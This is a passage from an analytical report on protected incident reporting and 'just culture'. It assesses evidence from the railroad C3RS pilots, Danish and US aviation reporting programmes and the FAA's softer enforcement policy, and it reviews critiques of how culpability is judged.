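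The cost of human-factors incidents per car moved also fell by 53 percent after the site began keeping better records of damaged switches, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The calculation excludes a month in which one derailment cost more than $2 million. This exclusion makes the drop look larger if the derailment happened after the change in record-keeping, and smaller if it happened before.

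### Sites 2 and 3

Interviewees at Site 2 gave the clearest explanation of how protection could prevent an accident. They said that crews who damaged a switch had sometimes tried to fix it themselves without telling a manager. The crews did not always fix it correctly, and the next train derailed. Once crews had protection, they reported the damage and the railroad repaired the switch at once.

This is a much more direct way for less punishment to reduce harm than the usual one, because nobody has to analyse a pattern of reports or persuade senior managers to spend money. Site 2's peer review team also tried to prevent crews from running through switches, but it was unsure whether this had worked, because crews kept doing it. If the benefit at Site 2 is real, it probably came from fixing individual switches. Protection from punishment may be especially valuable where a hidden mistake leaves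 a hazard for the next person.

The statistical evidence for a benefit is weaker than the explanation. Ranney and colleagues compared months of "high use" and "low use" at Site 2, rather than simply the years before and after it joined. They counted a month as high use if workers reported at least one run-through switch. Low use covered nearly four years before the system began and seven scattered months afterward. A month in which nobody ran through a switch would count as low use even if every worker was willing to report, so the measure depends on both how many mistakes workers made and how willing they were to disclose them.

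There were also few derailments, roughly 43 in the low-use months and 25 in the others. In a simple comparison, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six. The published result is statistically significant (p = 0.022) because the evaluators adjusted for heavy snow during the C3RS years. Their model assumes that derailments rise in direct proportion to snowfall. Snow does cause derailments, but this assumption implies that a month with no snow should have almost none.

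For injuries, the evaluators defined low use differently, as the years before the system plus a period of just over a year when the site was not carrying out corrective actions relevant to injuries, mainly because many members of the review team had left at once. Injuries fell while the team was active and returned to their old level when it was not. This pattern is more persuasive than an ordinary before-and-after comparison because a steady background improvement would not produce it.

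However, members of the review team helped decide which corrective actions could have affected injuries, and therefore which months counted as active. If they already knew when injuries had fallen, this could have influenced their choice. Staff turnover is also a normal part of running such a system. If injuries were at their old level during the inactive period, the average fall over the whole programme was about 13 percent rather than 18 percent.

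At Site 3, the 20 percent fall in yard derailments narrowly missed the evaluators' threshold for statistical significance. They still rated the system's impact as substantial, and the headline claim that derailments fell at three of the four sites includes Site 3. Derailments were not the programme's main focus at Site 3, where workers could not report minor ones through C3RS. The site also had no comparison group. Derailments fell by 40 percent without C3RS in the area used as a comparison for Site 4, so a 20 percent fall could easily have other causes.

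Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39 percent. The evaluators estimated that the railroad avoided 89 hearings and saved $890,000, and they listed the reduction among the system's effects on safety. Like the fall in disciplinary cases at Mersey Care, the reduction in hearings helps staff but is not evidence of greater safety.

### Site 4

Human-factors derailments at Site 4 fell from 3.8 to 2.2 a year, or 41 percent, the same percentage as at Site 1. But they fell by nearly the same percentage in the parts of the region that C3RS did not cover, from 103 to 62 a year, or 39 percent. Derailments of all causes fell less at Site 4 than in this comparison area, by 32 percent compared with 40 percent.

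The 32 percent fall was statistically significant and larger than the reductions at Sites 2 and 3. Without comparison data from Site 4, the evaluators could have counted the site as a fourth success. They had no such data for Sites 2 and 3, so nobody can tell whether those results would also have disappeared under comparison.

The results from Site 4 are too imprecise to show that the system was useless. The site had only about 16 human-factors derailments before the programme and 11 afterwards, so the data are consistent with C3RS having either halved or doubled them relative to the comparison area. Counting all derailments gives a larger sample and narrows the range to between 17 percent fewer and 56 percent more. The evaluators also could not adjust for changes in traffic, because the site gave no figures for the number of cars moved.

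Workers at Site 4 filed 3.10 reports a month for every 100 eligible staff, far more than at any other site. Site 1 averaged about 1.0 over its whole pilot, and Sites 2 and 3 never exceeded 0.8. Judging the programme by its reporting rate would have put Site 4 first, although it was the only one of the four sites with no apparent improvement in safety.

Many of its reports were of little use, often because they lacked the detail the review team needed to find a cause. Ranney and colleagues thought some workers cared more about immunity than about preventing the next accident, and interviewees described an emphasis on getting "out of jail free". Union members of the review team did not help carry out corrective actions, and the senior managers who were supposed to approve those actions did not do their job.

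Managers also broke trust by disciplining workers in several disputes over whether their reports qualified for protection, and reports became even less detailed afterwards. Some workers may therefore have written thin reports out of fear rather than opportunism. Workers who want immunity and workers who expect punishment both have reason to write as little as possible, and a remedy for one problem could make the other worse. The review team wanted to require each crew member to file a report to qualify for protection, which would have given the team more information. National union officials objected, and Site 4 left the programme when its pilot ended.

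Ranney and colleagues also used the four pilot sites to examine the argument that immunity makes people careless. Derailments did not increase at any of them. The data make a harmful effect very unlikely at Site 1. At Site 4, where workers used the protection most, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest harmful effect.

### Measures and periods chosen site by site

Ranney and colleagues chose what to analyse separately for each of the four railroads. They first asked staff at each site what kinds of accident the system should have affected, and checked which corrective actions the site had carried out. This makes sense because a yard that has spent five years improving its switches should have fewer derailments, but there is no reason to expect fewer sprained ankles.

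However, this approach gives evaluators many chances to find an improvement. They could count all derailments, those from human error or only those from damaged switches. They could also divide the data at the start of the programme, at the first corrective action or at a date when interviewees said that safety had improved. The last option is especially risky, because if a date is chosen because accidents fell after it, the comparison will show an improvement even if the programme had no effect.

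The evaluators set a threshold at which an ineffective programme would appear to succeed 2.5 percent of the time in a single test. The chance of at least one false success grows with the number of tests:

*chance of a false success = 1 − 0.975ⁿ, where n is the number of independent tests*

With 10 combinations of measure and period at each site, the chance is 22 percent for one site and 64 percent across four. The evaluators probably ran fewer tests than this, and their interviews narrowed the options. But if the people interviewed already know how a measure has moved, that knowledge can influence the choice even when nobody tests the measure formally.

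The evaluation reported injury results selectively. Sites 2, 3 and 4 all supplied injury records, but the site-by-site results give injury figures only for Site 2, where injuries had fallen.

Site 1's fall in derailments is too large for this kind of selection to explain, because a p-value below 0.001 would be unlikely to arise by chance even in 10 attempts. The injury result at Site 2 (p = 0.003) might also remain significant after allowing for 10 attempts, but the derailment result there would not. The derailment result at Site 3 did not meet the threshold even without that allowance. The evaluators could have avoided much of this doubt by recording each site's measures and dates before looking at its accident data, or by also publishing one standard set of measures for every site.

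### Corrective actions and tracking across the wider programme

C3RS grew after the pilots, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 23 participating railroads in August 2022. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) evaluated this larger programme through surveys, workshops and discussions with staff at five railroads.

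Multer and colleagues' evidence on harm is weak. FRA staff compared accident rates per million train miles at participating railroads with those at other railroads. The participants had lower rates in some cases, but not consistently over time. Multer and colleagues note that the comparison could not account for other safety measures the railroads had taken. Railroads also volunteer for the programme, as hospitals do for just culture, so even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret.

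The evaluation is more informative about what railroads did with the reports. The researchers sorted 232 corrective actions into four types:

| Type | Examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative or organizational | New procedures, training, supervision | 101 | 43.5% |
| Symbolic | Signs, job aids, written notices | 63 | 27.2% |
| Engineering | Safer equipment, sensors, physical barriers | 36 | 15.5% |
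| Behavioural | Wearing protective gear, using the proper procedure | 32 | 13.8% |

Most of these changes still relied on people reading, remembering or obeying something. The most common response was a written communication, at 20 percent of the total, while railroads installed new equipment in only 2 percent of cases. In 11 cases, the action was essentially to follow the existing rules. The railroads chose which actions to send to FRA, so the full record may be even less impressive.

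Changes other than engineering ones can also work, and some of the simplest responses from the pilots were sensible. Three sites redesigned the bulletins that tell crews about temporary speed limits, because crews found them hard to read. Site 3 moved a rubbish container after a truck serving it blocked the track. One action at Site 4, a poster reminding crews to take old paperwork out of the cab, seems less likely to prevent an accident. To find out which of these changes helped, a railroad would have to count the relevant close calls or accidents before and after each one.

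The pilot sites for the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) supplied little evidence that they checked whether their corrective actions worked, and their records did not always show whether an action had been carried out. Five years later, Multer and colleagues found that only one of their sources, Metro-North Railroad in the New York area, formally tracked reports, corrective actions and safety data together. Metro-North employs a full-time manager to run C3RS. When the railroad already knows who was involved in an event, its review team invites that worker to a confidential interview. These interviews have turned one-sentence reports into full analyses.

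Elsewhere, review teams still complained that reports lacked detail. Some workers did not know what to include, and others feared that managers would identify them. This fear is reasonable at very small railroads, where the time of day and type of job may be enough to identify someone. Some managers saw the programme as a "get out of jail free card". The agreements defining which events qualified were sometimes so unclear that workers filed reports in good faith and then faced discipline.

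Confidentiality makes the reports less useful. NASA removes details that could identify a worker, including some that would help explain the event. It also holds each report for at least 30 days, and processing can take up to 90, though it can warn a railroad of an urgent hazard within about five. When its analysts call workers for more information, only 50 to 60 percent respond. Less protection would give the review team better information about each event, but workers would probably report fewer of them.

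Reports fell by 64 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut train services and staff. By May 2024 they had still not returned to their 2018 peak, even though more railroads had joined. Multer and colleagues nevertheless treat the long-term growth in reports as a sign of the programme's success, although what happened at Site 4 is a strong reason not to.

### The return of the freight railroads

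The two freight railroads in the original test, Sites 1 and 4, both left after their pilots. Site 1's managers and unions considered their pilot a success, but they worried about confidentiality, and management feared that outsiders would recognize the railroad in a shared industry database that FRA planned. When Ranney and colleagues published their evaluation in 2019, all eight participating railroads had passenger service. C3RS therefore continued mainly on passenger lines, although the best evidence for it came from a freight operation.

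In March 2023, all Class I railroads, the largest freight railroads, committed to joining the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers the first nine months of a pilot at one of them. The pilot was open to engineers and conductors at three terminals. It was planned to last 12 months and was later extended to about 18.

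Many of the old problems had returned. Workers doubted that the system would keep their names secret or protect them from discipline. Review team members suspected that the short pilot made this worse, because the railroad had previously started safety initiatives and dropped them after a year. FRA's original pilots had lasted five years, partly to give trust time to develop. The introduction at each terminal took two days and was held between jobs, so anyone who was absent missed it. Reports often had too little detail to analyze properly.

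Each terminal had its own review team, whose members knew the local tracks well enough to make sense of some vague reports. But the teams rarely passed on what they learned. One team found that outdated terminology was creating a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not proposed a wider change.

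The Federal Railroad Administration published no results on derailments, other accidents or injuries from this pilot, and did not compare the pilot terminals with others. The evaluation was meant to improve how the railroad ran the programme, and in nine months at three terminals it could have detected only a very large effect. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence on whether C3RS reduces harm.

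A large freight railroad could provide much better evidence. An evaluator would need about 350 derailments in the group without C3RS, and a similar amount of traffic in the group with it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in derailments. Even after derailments declined in the comparison area for Site 4, it had 234 per year. If a region of that size introduced C3RS at a randomly chosen half of its yards and waited three years before extending it to the rest, it would have roughly enough data, or somewhat too little if derailments were concentrated in a few yards.

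## Protected reporting and softer enforcement in aviation

The designers of the railroad scheme modelled it on aviation, which most advocates of just culture also take as their model. Airlines became very safe over the same decades that the industry learned to protect people who report mistakes, but the timing alone does not show that protection made them safer. Three reforms are well documented: a Danish law of 2001, the reporting programmes that US airlines run with their unions, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) decision to replace many penalties with counselling and training from 2015. Reports led to some useful repairs, but the published official reviews of these reforms did not measure whether accidents or dangerous events became rarer.

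### Denmark's law of 2001

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television that controllers did not report some losses of separation because they feared sanctions, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). In a loss of separation, aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. A parliamentary committee took up the matter, and a new law came into force in August 2001.

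The law required pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and airports to report a long list of events, and those who failed to do so could be fined. Those who reported within 72 hours were immune from prosecution and discipline based on their reports. Revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Employers could still retrain controllers or withdraw their certification, but only to ensure competence.

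The rules also made it risky not to report. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller kept immunity only by reporting it too. Since either of them might file a report, each had a reason to file promptly.

The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) draws on an account by Peter Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. It states that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of lost separation rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

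All 15 of the earlier reports therefore seem to have concerned lost separation, and more than 900 of the new ones concerned other events. Controllers now had to report radio failures, radar failures and departures from procedure, for example. The 65-fold increase mostly reflects kinds of events they had not reported before. The tripling of separation reports better indicates whether controllers had become more candid. If the true number of separation losses stayed the same, controllers had previously reported at most about a third of them.

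Reports from pilots, who already had a reporting system, rose by just over 75 percent, according to Denmark's international conference paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). It is unclear whether the promise of immunity caused this increase, because the duty to report began at the same time.

The government's paper describes the new system as a significant improvement, but its figures cover only reporting. Naviair described the safety improvement as gathering information in a more focused way and sharing it better. Neither account gives the underlying rate of dangerous events, and nobody seems to have published one. Naviair might have been able to measure it, because its investigators used radar recordings to reconstruct reported events. If it had kept recordings from before the law, it could have searched samples from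 both periods for aircraft that came too close, including cases nobody had reported.

### How US airlines decide which reports to protect

In the United States, airline employees get similar protection by agreement. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline, the FAA and usually a union sign a memorandum that covers one group of workers, such as pilots or mechanics. By January 2009, 73 airlines had signed 172 of these memorandums, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

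An employee who may have broken a safety rule files a report with the airline, normally within 24 hours. A committee with a member from each party then decides whether to accept it. Reports that involve criminal activity or an "intentional disregard for safety" do not qualify. The members must agree, but if they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

If an accepted report is the only evidence, the FAA takes no action and the airline cannot use the report to discipline the employee. If there is other evidence, the FAA sends a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline may then require extra training, but it still cannot base discipline on the report.

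Committee members told FAA that they had trouble interpreting "intentional disregard". FAA's guidance gave only two examples, both fairly easy cases. In one, a first officer who had not checked the top of the wing for ice claimed to have finished the pre-flight inspection. In the other, a mechanic knowingly used an unauthorized lubricant to avoid a delay.

An accident in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006 was a harder case. It killed a contract mechanic who was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed a report within a day, and they received warning letters after the committee accepted it. An FAA inspector thought they had been reckless and complained to the inspector general. The FAA's member of the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, passed the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union. Accident investigators later listed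 poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to publicize a ban on running engines above idle near the terminal among the contributing factors.

The inspector general wanted FAA to exclude accidents from the programme, arguing that federal investigators examine them anyway, so immunity would yield little extra information. FAA disagreed, saying that employees might be more candid in a protected report than in an interview with an investigator. Excluding accidents would tie protection partly to the outcome of a mistake, as the Danish law and the railroad scheme do.

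Airlines and pilots also disagreed about what counts as punishment. According to the pilots' union, many pilots saw extra training or a test flight after a report as punishment. Pilots at Delta, American, US Airways and Comair left their reporting programmes over such disputes, although Delta's pilots returned in 2009.

### What happened to the airlines' reports

In 2009, the FAA had no way to analyse the reports nationally. Its inspectors sent headquarters a quarterly summary for each airline, which typically gave the number of reports but not what they were about. One airline had 310 reports in a quarter and listed three safety improvements. The FAA could not check whether the other reports described problems that were also occurring at other airlines.

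The auditors found the same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude and skipping checklist items, in one quarterly summary after another. They took this to mean that the airlines' programmes were ineffective. The repetition is a reason to examine the corrective actions more closely, but the problems could also have kept appearing because pilots had become more willing to report them. The auditors could not examine the underlying reports because the airlines held them under strict confidentiality rules.

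FAA has since gathered far more data in a shared safety database called ASIAS. By 2013 it contained confidential, voluntarily submitted data covering 95 percent of US airline operations, AIN (2019) reported. But an audit by DOT OIG (2021) found that FAA inspectors still had no access to information about national trends. FAA did not expect the database to be fully able to predict risks until 2025, according to HSToday.

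The 2009 audit examined how the FAA ran the programmes and did not estimate their effect on accidents. The pilots' disputes created an opportunity to estimate it, because Delta's pilots were outside the programme for about two years while pilots at many other airlines stayed in. Flight-recorder data would show whether risky approaches and landings became more common at Delta than elsewhere, although Delta's 2008 merger with Northwest would complicate the comparison.

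### Controllers' reports and a rise in recorded errors

The FAA started a similar programme for its own air traffic controllers in 2008 and had extended it to every facility by October 2010. Controllers had filed more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011, according to DOT OIG's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight, Accountability* (2012).

The number of recorded errors in which a controller failed to keep aircraft far enough apart rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in the 2009 financial year to 1,887 in 2010. FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. The inspector general believed that other factors were contributing, according to a Department of Transportation list of management challenges, and disputed FAA's explanation again in *FAA’s Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013). Report counts alone could not settle the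 disagreement, because either more errors or better reporting would raise them.

Automatic detection could have helped, because FAA had a system that flagged losses of separation whether or not a controller reported them. In 2013, however, DOT OIG told the Senate that FAA investigated only the alerts in which aircraft had less than 70 percent of the required distance between them. Automatic detection was also expanding at the time, which would have raised the number of recorded errors. A fair comparison would need facilities where the detection equipment had worked in the same way throughout.

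The controllers' programme also shows how confidentiality can hinder corrective action. Committees left about half of the reports on specific events unverified, because contacting the facility could have revealed a controller's mistake to managers. One manager who asked for data on local errors received records with the times and working positions removed, which made them useless for analysis.

Committees also rarely assigned training, doing so for 108 of about 8,500 reports in 2011, or 1.3 percent. In one case, a controller who had qualified for a position only eight days earlier let a small plane and a Boeing 737 get too close. The manager asked for more training, but the committee refused because the controller had no history of poor performance, although eight days was too little time to establish one. Just culture is supposed to replace punishment with learning, but the committee appears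 to have refused the training for fear of seeming to punish the controller.

### FAA's change of enforcement policy

The FAA was already lenient toward people who reported their violations, and in 2015 it extended this leniency to people whose violations it discovered itself. Under its Compliance Program, inspectors should respond to most violations with counselling, training or a change in procedures, provided the person or company is willing and able to comply. The FAA reserves legal enforcement for reckless or intentional conduct, unacceptable risks and operators that fail to fix a problem, though repeated violations may also lead to enforcement.

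The number of enforcement actions, which include warning letters as well as fines and suspensions, fell sharply. The table shows how many were closed in the 2012 and 2019 financial years, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020).

| FAA office | 2012 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Standards (airlines, pilots, mechanics) | 4,998 | 881 | −82% |
| Hazardous materials | 1,788 | 578 | −68% |
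| Drug and alcohol testing | 1,289 | 345 | −73% |
| Security and incident response | 579 | 378 | −35% |
| Aircraft certification | 280 | 28 | −90% |
| Medical certification | 142 | 451 | +218% |
| Airport safety | 3 | 0 | −100% |
| Total | 9,079 | 2,661 | −71% |

The FAA's enforcement softened less than the fall in total actions suggests. Most of the fall was in administrative actions, mainly warning letters and letters of correction, which dropped from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000. Inspectors were mostly giving advice where they would once have sent a letter. Legal enforcement declined only slightly. The typical fine stayed between $5,000 and $6,000, while the typical suspension lengthened from 60 days to 90. Actions increased in the medical office, which was not part of the programme.

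Two years into the new policy, FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, called it an "overwhelming success" by any measure. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he said that enforcement actions had fallen by 70 percent and that FAA had corrected more than 8,000 safety issues without them. The drop in enforcement actions shows that inspectors followed the policy, and it would have happened even if pilots were breaking more rules. The number of corrected issues is more relevant to safety, but Bahrami gave no comparable count for the old policy.

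### What FAA evaluated

GAO found in 2020 that FAA had not evaluated the programme's effect across the agency and had no plans to do so. Of the eight offices that enforce safety rules, three had begun their own evaluations, two planned to, and three had no plans to. Officials at one of the last three said nobody had told them to. Officials at another thought an evaluation was unnecessary because they already understood the benefits.

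Officials at five of the seven FAA field offices GAO interviewed thought the policy had improved compliance, as did eight of 13 industry associations and other organizations. Their experience is some evidence that it did, but many of those interviewed represented people who now faced fewer penalties.

DOT's inspector general had found cases in which cooperation failed. A maintenance contractor for Allegiant Air left required inspections undone for 20 months. FAA inspectors repeatedly used the softer measures, but FAA did not move on to enforcement even though its guidance required it. Leniency does not explain all of FAA's failings at Allegiant. The inspector general also found that inspectors had not consistently documented the risks from 36 in-flight engine shutdowns since 2011, four years before the policy changed.

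The FAA also lacked good evidence that its older, more punitive approach worked. In 2004, the GAO urged it to evaluate both its penalties and its self-reporting programmes. The lack of an evaluation after 2015 is therefore not a reason to prefer the older policy.

FAA has since done much of what GAO asked. It set up a council to oversee the programme in 2021 and was again collecting data centrally by 2022. *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), an internal FAA order, requires a yearly report to the agency's head on violation trends and ways to make the programme more effective. In May 2025 FAA showed GAO that it had completed annual assessments over the previous four years, and GAO closed its recommendation.

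These assessments are internal, and the one goal GAO describes is that people correct the violations FAA discovers. Meeting that goal would not show whether violations or accidents have become rarer. Trends in recorded violations are also hard to interpret because they depend on how closely inspectors look. For example, airport inspectors recorded more violations after they began concentrating on particular problems in 2017. FAA does not seem to have published any estimate of the policy's effect on accidents.

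### Hazards found and fixed

The best evidence for these reforms is a set of specific hazards that people reported and someone then fixed:

- Controllers in Chicago reported problems in telling crews that construction had shortened a runway. FAA issued an order that corrected the problem nationwide.
- Other controllers' reports helped FAA deal with incorrect altitude readings in cold weather, when an aircraft can be lower than its instruments indicate.
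- An airline told FAA that its mechanics had installed the wrong parts many times. Investigators traced some of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue. The airline worked with FAA on a fix and shared it with others.
- Danish reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway at the wrong time, and the authorities took action.

These cases are more persuasive than totals. A crew that does not know a runway is shorter than usual could run off the end, so better warnings very probably reduce the risk, though nobody can say by how much. NATCA, the controllers' union, argues in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that much of the information might not otherwise have been collected. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes how a joint government-industry team used voluntary reports in its safety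 work.

Not all of the examples depend on immunity. A controller who points out a badly publicized runway closure is not confessing to anything and would have little to fear under a stricter policy. The altitude problem was already familiar, and the reports mainly helped get it fixed. The parts catalogue is the best example for just culture, because the airline had to admit to violations before anyone could find the cause. FAA officials said that airlines had become more willing to make such admissions. The airline has since reported fewer wrong parts, which is encouraging, though the number again depends on what it chooses to report.

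### Why the accident record cannot settle the question

The accident record is not enough to show that the FAA's Compliance Program played a large role in the continuing fall in fatal accidents. FAA officials told GAO that the program had, though they acknowledged it was not the only cause.

Airline accidents are too rare to reveal most changes in risk. Suppose a country has one fatal airline accident every five years on average, and a reform halves the danger. The chance of five years without an accident would rise from 37 percent to 61 percent, so such a period would be weak evidence that the reform had worked. Larger US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. The FAA changed its policy six years into that period, when the accident record had very little room to improve.

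Over longer periods there are enough accidents to see a clear decline, but much else changed over the same periods. Engines became more reliable. Cockpit systems began to warn crews that they were about to hit the ground or another aircraft. Pilots practised emergencies in better simulators, and airlines trained junior crew members to challenge a captain's mistakes. Protected reporting may have contributed to the decline by helping to show where such improvements were needed, but the accident rate alone is not enough to measure its contribution.

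Private flying offers better data, with roughly 200 fatal accidents a year in the United States, and the 2015 policy also applies to private pilots. But the FAA introduced the policy nationwide at about the same time, which left no comparison group. In 2017 the FAA also began letting many private pilots fly without the usual medical certificate, which could have affected accident rates too.

The FAA could have adopted the policy first for private pilots in a randomly chosen half of its field offices. With about 100 fatal accidents a year in each half, comparing the two halves over three to four years would have given the agency an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction in fatal accidents.

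## The criticism that just culture became a management slogan

Critics of just culture, some of whom support its aims, argue that many organizations adopted the phrase but changed little else. They say that staff often do not know what the policy means and that managers still decide what counts as an honest mistake. They also say that managers can discipline employees using flowcharts meant to protect them, and that judging one person's conduct does not address staffing, equipment or management decisions. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, surveys and experiments with hypothetical cases, so it is better suited to showing how just culture can go wrong than to measuring how often this happens.

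### The name without the practice

In Rafferty and Oates's recorded talk, *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture*, Amanda Oates, who led the reform at Mersey Care, said that many people in other organizations discuss just culture but cannot define it or name the research behind it. She said the term had become "like a new buzzword". This is an impression rather than a count, and Oates was recommending a rival version of just culture. She also said that harm at Mersey Care had fallen as reporting rose, but gave no figures.

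American hospitals now have an official reason to say they practice just culture. A federal patient-safety measure that took effect in 2025 names it, according to an ECRI news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review. If hospitals can satisfy the measure with a written policy, more of them will write one. Pennsylvania's hospitals had overstated their adoption of just culture years before the measure existed. According to a physician newsletter from Premier Health (2026), a US hospital group, just culture has been in the group's personnel policies for more than a decade, but its procedure for judging conduct is complex and staff do not always use it fully.

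Researchers found nearly the reverse at one English hospital trust, where much of the practice existed without the name. For *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers, and observed five meetings at which staff reviewed incidents and deaths. Only three of the 20 interviewees had heard of just culture, and two consultants whose job included leading investigations had not. The three who knew the term defined it differently. One gave Reason's definition and the other two gave versions of Dekker's.

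Yet the meetings followed many just-culture principles. Staff left out the names of the people involved, discussions usually opened with a reminder that the aim was not to assign blame, and participants looked for organizational causes. The junior doctors and students, who were most afraid of blame, did not see this. No doctor below consultant grade attended the two trust-wide meetings, and most of the junior doctors and students did not know how the trust handled incidents. Some feared racial discrimination or expected investigators to overlook the organization's part in an incident. Four interviewees brought up Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor convicted of manslaughter after a child's death.

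The study covered volunteers at a single trust, included no nurses, and relied on meetings whose participants knew researchers were watching. Still, it identifies a problem that a policy audit would miss. A fair process cannot make junior doctors more willing to report if they know nothing about it. Including this trust would also distort a comparison like Edwards's, because a respondent who had never heard of just culture would be unlikely to report that the hospital had adopted it.

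Airline staff know the term much better, but many cannot say what it means for them. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* (Schuit and Scott, 2021) surveyed 291 pilots and 41 managers, mostly in Europe.

| Answer | Pilots | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| My airline has a just culture | 83% | 92% |
| The line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is clear to me | 71% | 49% |
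| It is clear which actions could bring repercussions for a pilot | 46% | 45% |
| My airline applies standards of accountability consistently | 49% | 53% |

Reason's definition requires everyone to know where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. By that standard, many respondents described a just culture that lacked a defining part. Two airlines supplied nearly four-fifths of the answers, so the percentages may not hold for the industry, but the contrast between the table's first row and the others is too large to dismiss.

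### Who draws the line

Managers were less sure than pilots where the line was, although managers usually decide whether someone has crossed it. Sidney Dekker thinks clearer guidance would not solve this. He argued in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2008) that culpability is a judgment somebody makes after the act, not a feature of the act that an investigator can discover, and that definitions only move the judgment elsewhere. One aviation guide, for example, defines negligence as conduct below the "normal" standard that lacks "reasonable" care, so someone still has to decide what is normal and reasonable.

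The usual flowchart questions have the same weakness. A manager must ask whether the employee knowingly broke a procedure, but workers knowingly adapt procedures all the time, because the written steps don't fit the situation or there is no time to follow them. Calling an adaptation a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. Dekker concluded that an organization should worry less about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior than about who draws it.

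Dekker's main example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. The surgeon testified that only medical students had been there to assist. The deaths could also be evidence that the country checked incoming surgeons badly, or that the hospital lacked quality control. Each account leads to a different remedy, so whoever chooses the account largely chooses the remedy.

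Two of Dekker's other cases suggest that drawing the line in the wrong place can lead to the loss of safety information. Incident reports fell by half after Dutch air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors obtained the recording from a fatal 1995 crash. Courts rather than managers drew the line in these cases, but employees who distrust their manager's judgment have a similar reason to keep quiet.

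Sam Cromie of Trinity College Dublin, who studied culpability judgments with a colleague named Bott, found that the line also moves within a single company. Cromie, in *Just Culture’s shifting “line in the sand”*, describes a scenario given to aviation maintenance staff. George, a junior technician, uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, which costs the company $200,000. Respondents choose a penalty, from nothing to dismissal. The fuller version of the story adds these facts:

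- The company stocked only one of the correct tools, and George would have had to wait an hour for it.
- George had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved one.
- The manager had just left for a safety meeting after telling George to have the job done by the time the meeting ended.
- A doctor's letter that morning had asked George to come in for tests on a lump.

Staff generally reasoned in line with just culture, but their starting level of discipline varied by site, region, job and experience. Operational staff tended to favour harsher penalties than managers did, and North Americans harsher ones than Europeans. This complicates the complaint about managers' power, because a panel of George's co-workers might have treated him more severely than his manager would. Managers may also have been more lenient because the $200,000 was hypothetical.

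People judging an incident are also swayed by its outcome, even when the conduct is identical. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three invented hospital incidents with investigation findings, varying only how badly the patient was hurt. Participants then chose from a list of recommendations, two of which were punitive. The table shows how many chose at least one punitive recommendation.

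| Group | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| Health staff (71) | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Patient-safety experts (41) | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

Expertise barely weakened the bias on this measure, although Lea and colleagues concluded that it does weaken it. The rise from low harm to death was about ten percentage points among both experts and the public, but the experts' rise amounts to only four people.

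Participants also rated how responsible the staff were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.99 when the patient was barely harmed to 3.25 when the patient died. Members of the public averaged 3.67, while experts with a clinical background averaged 2.82. The gap between these two groups was about three times the gap between the two patient outcomes, which fits Dekker's argument well.

The bias was stronger in an experiment at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* Sixty-two doctors who supervise trainee GPs marked written cases that differed only in the last sentence. They gave the trainee's diagnostic decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Marks of 5 and below meant insufficient performance, so a bad outcome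 could be enough to fail a trainee who would otherwise have passed.

Dekker accepts that people can make such judgments, and a technologist who forges a colleague's initials is a fairly easy case under almost any description. Shortcuts and adaptations are harder to judge, and most disputed cases are likely to involve them. Dekker recommends agreeing in advance who will decide, including people who do the same job, and keeping the employee's direct manager from being the first to handle the case. US airlines already share the decision among management, the union and the regulator. Their committees still struggled to interpret "intentional disregard for safety", so sharing the decision makes the process fairer but doesn't make clear which behavior is unacceptable.

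### Flowcharts as disciplinary tools

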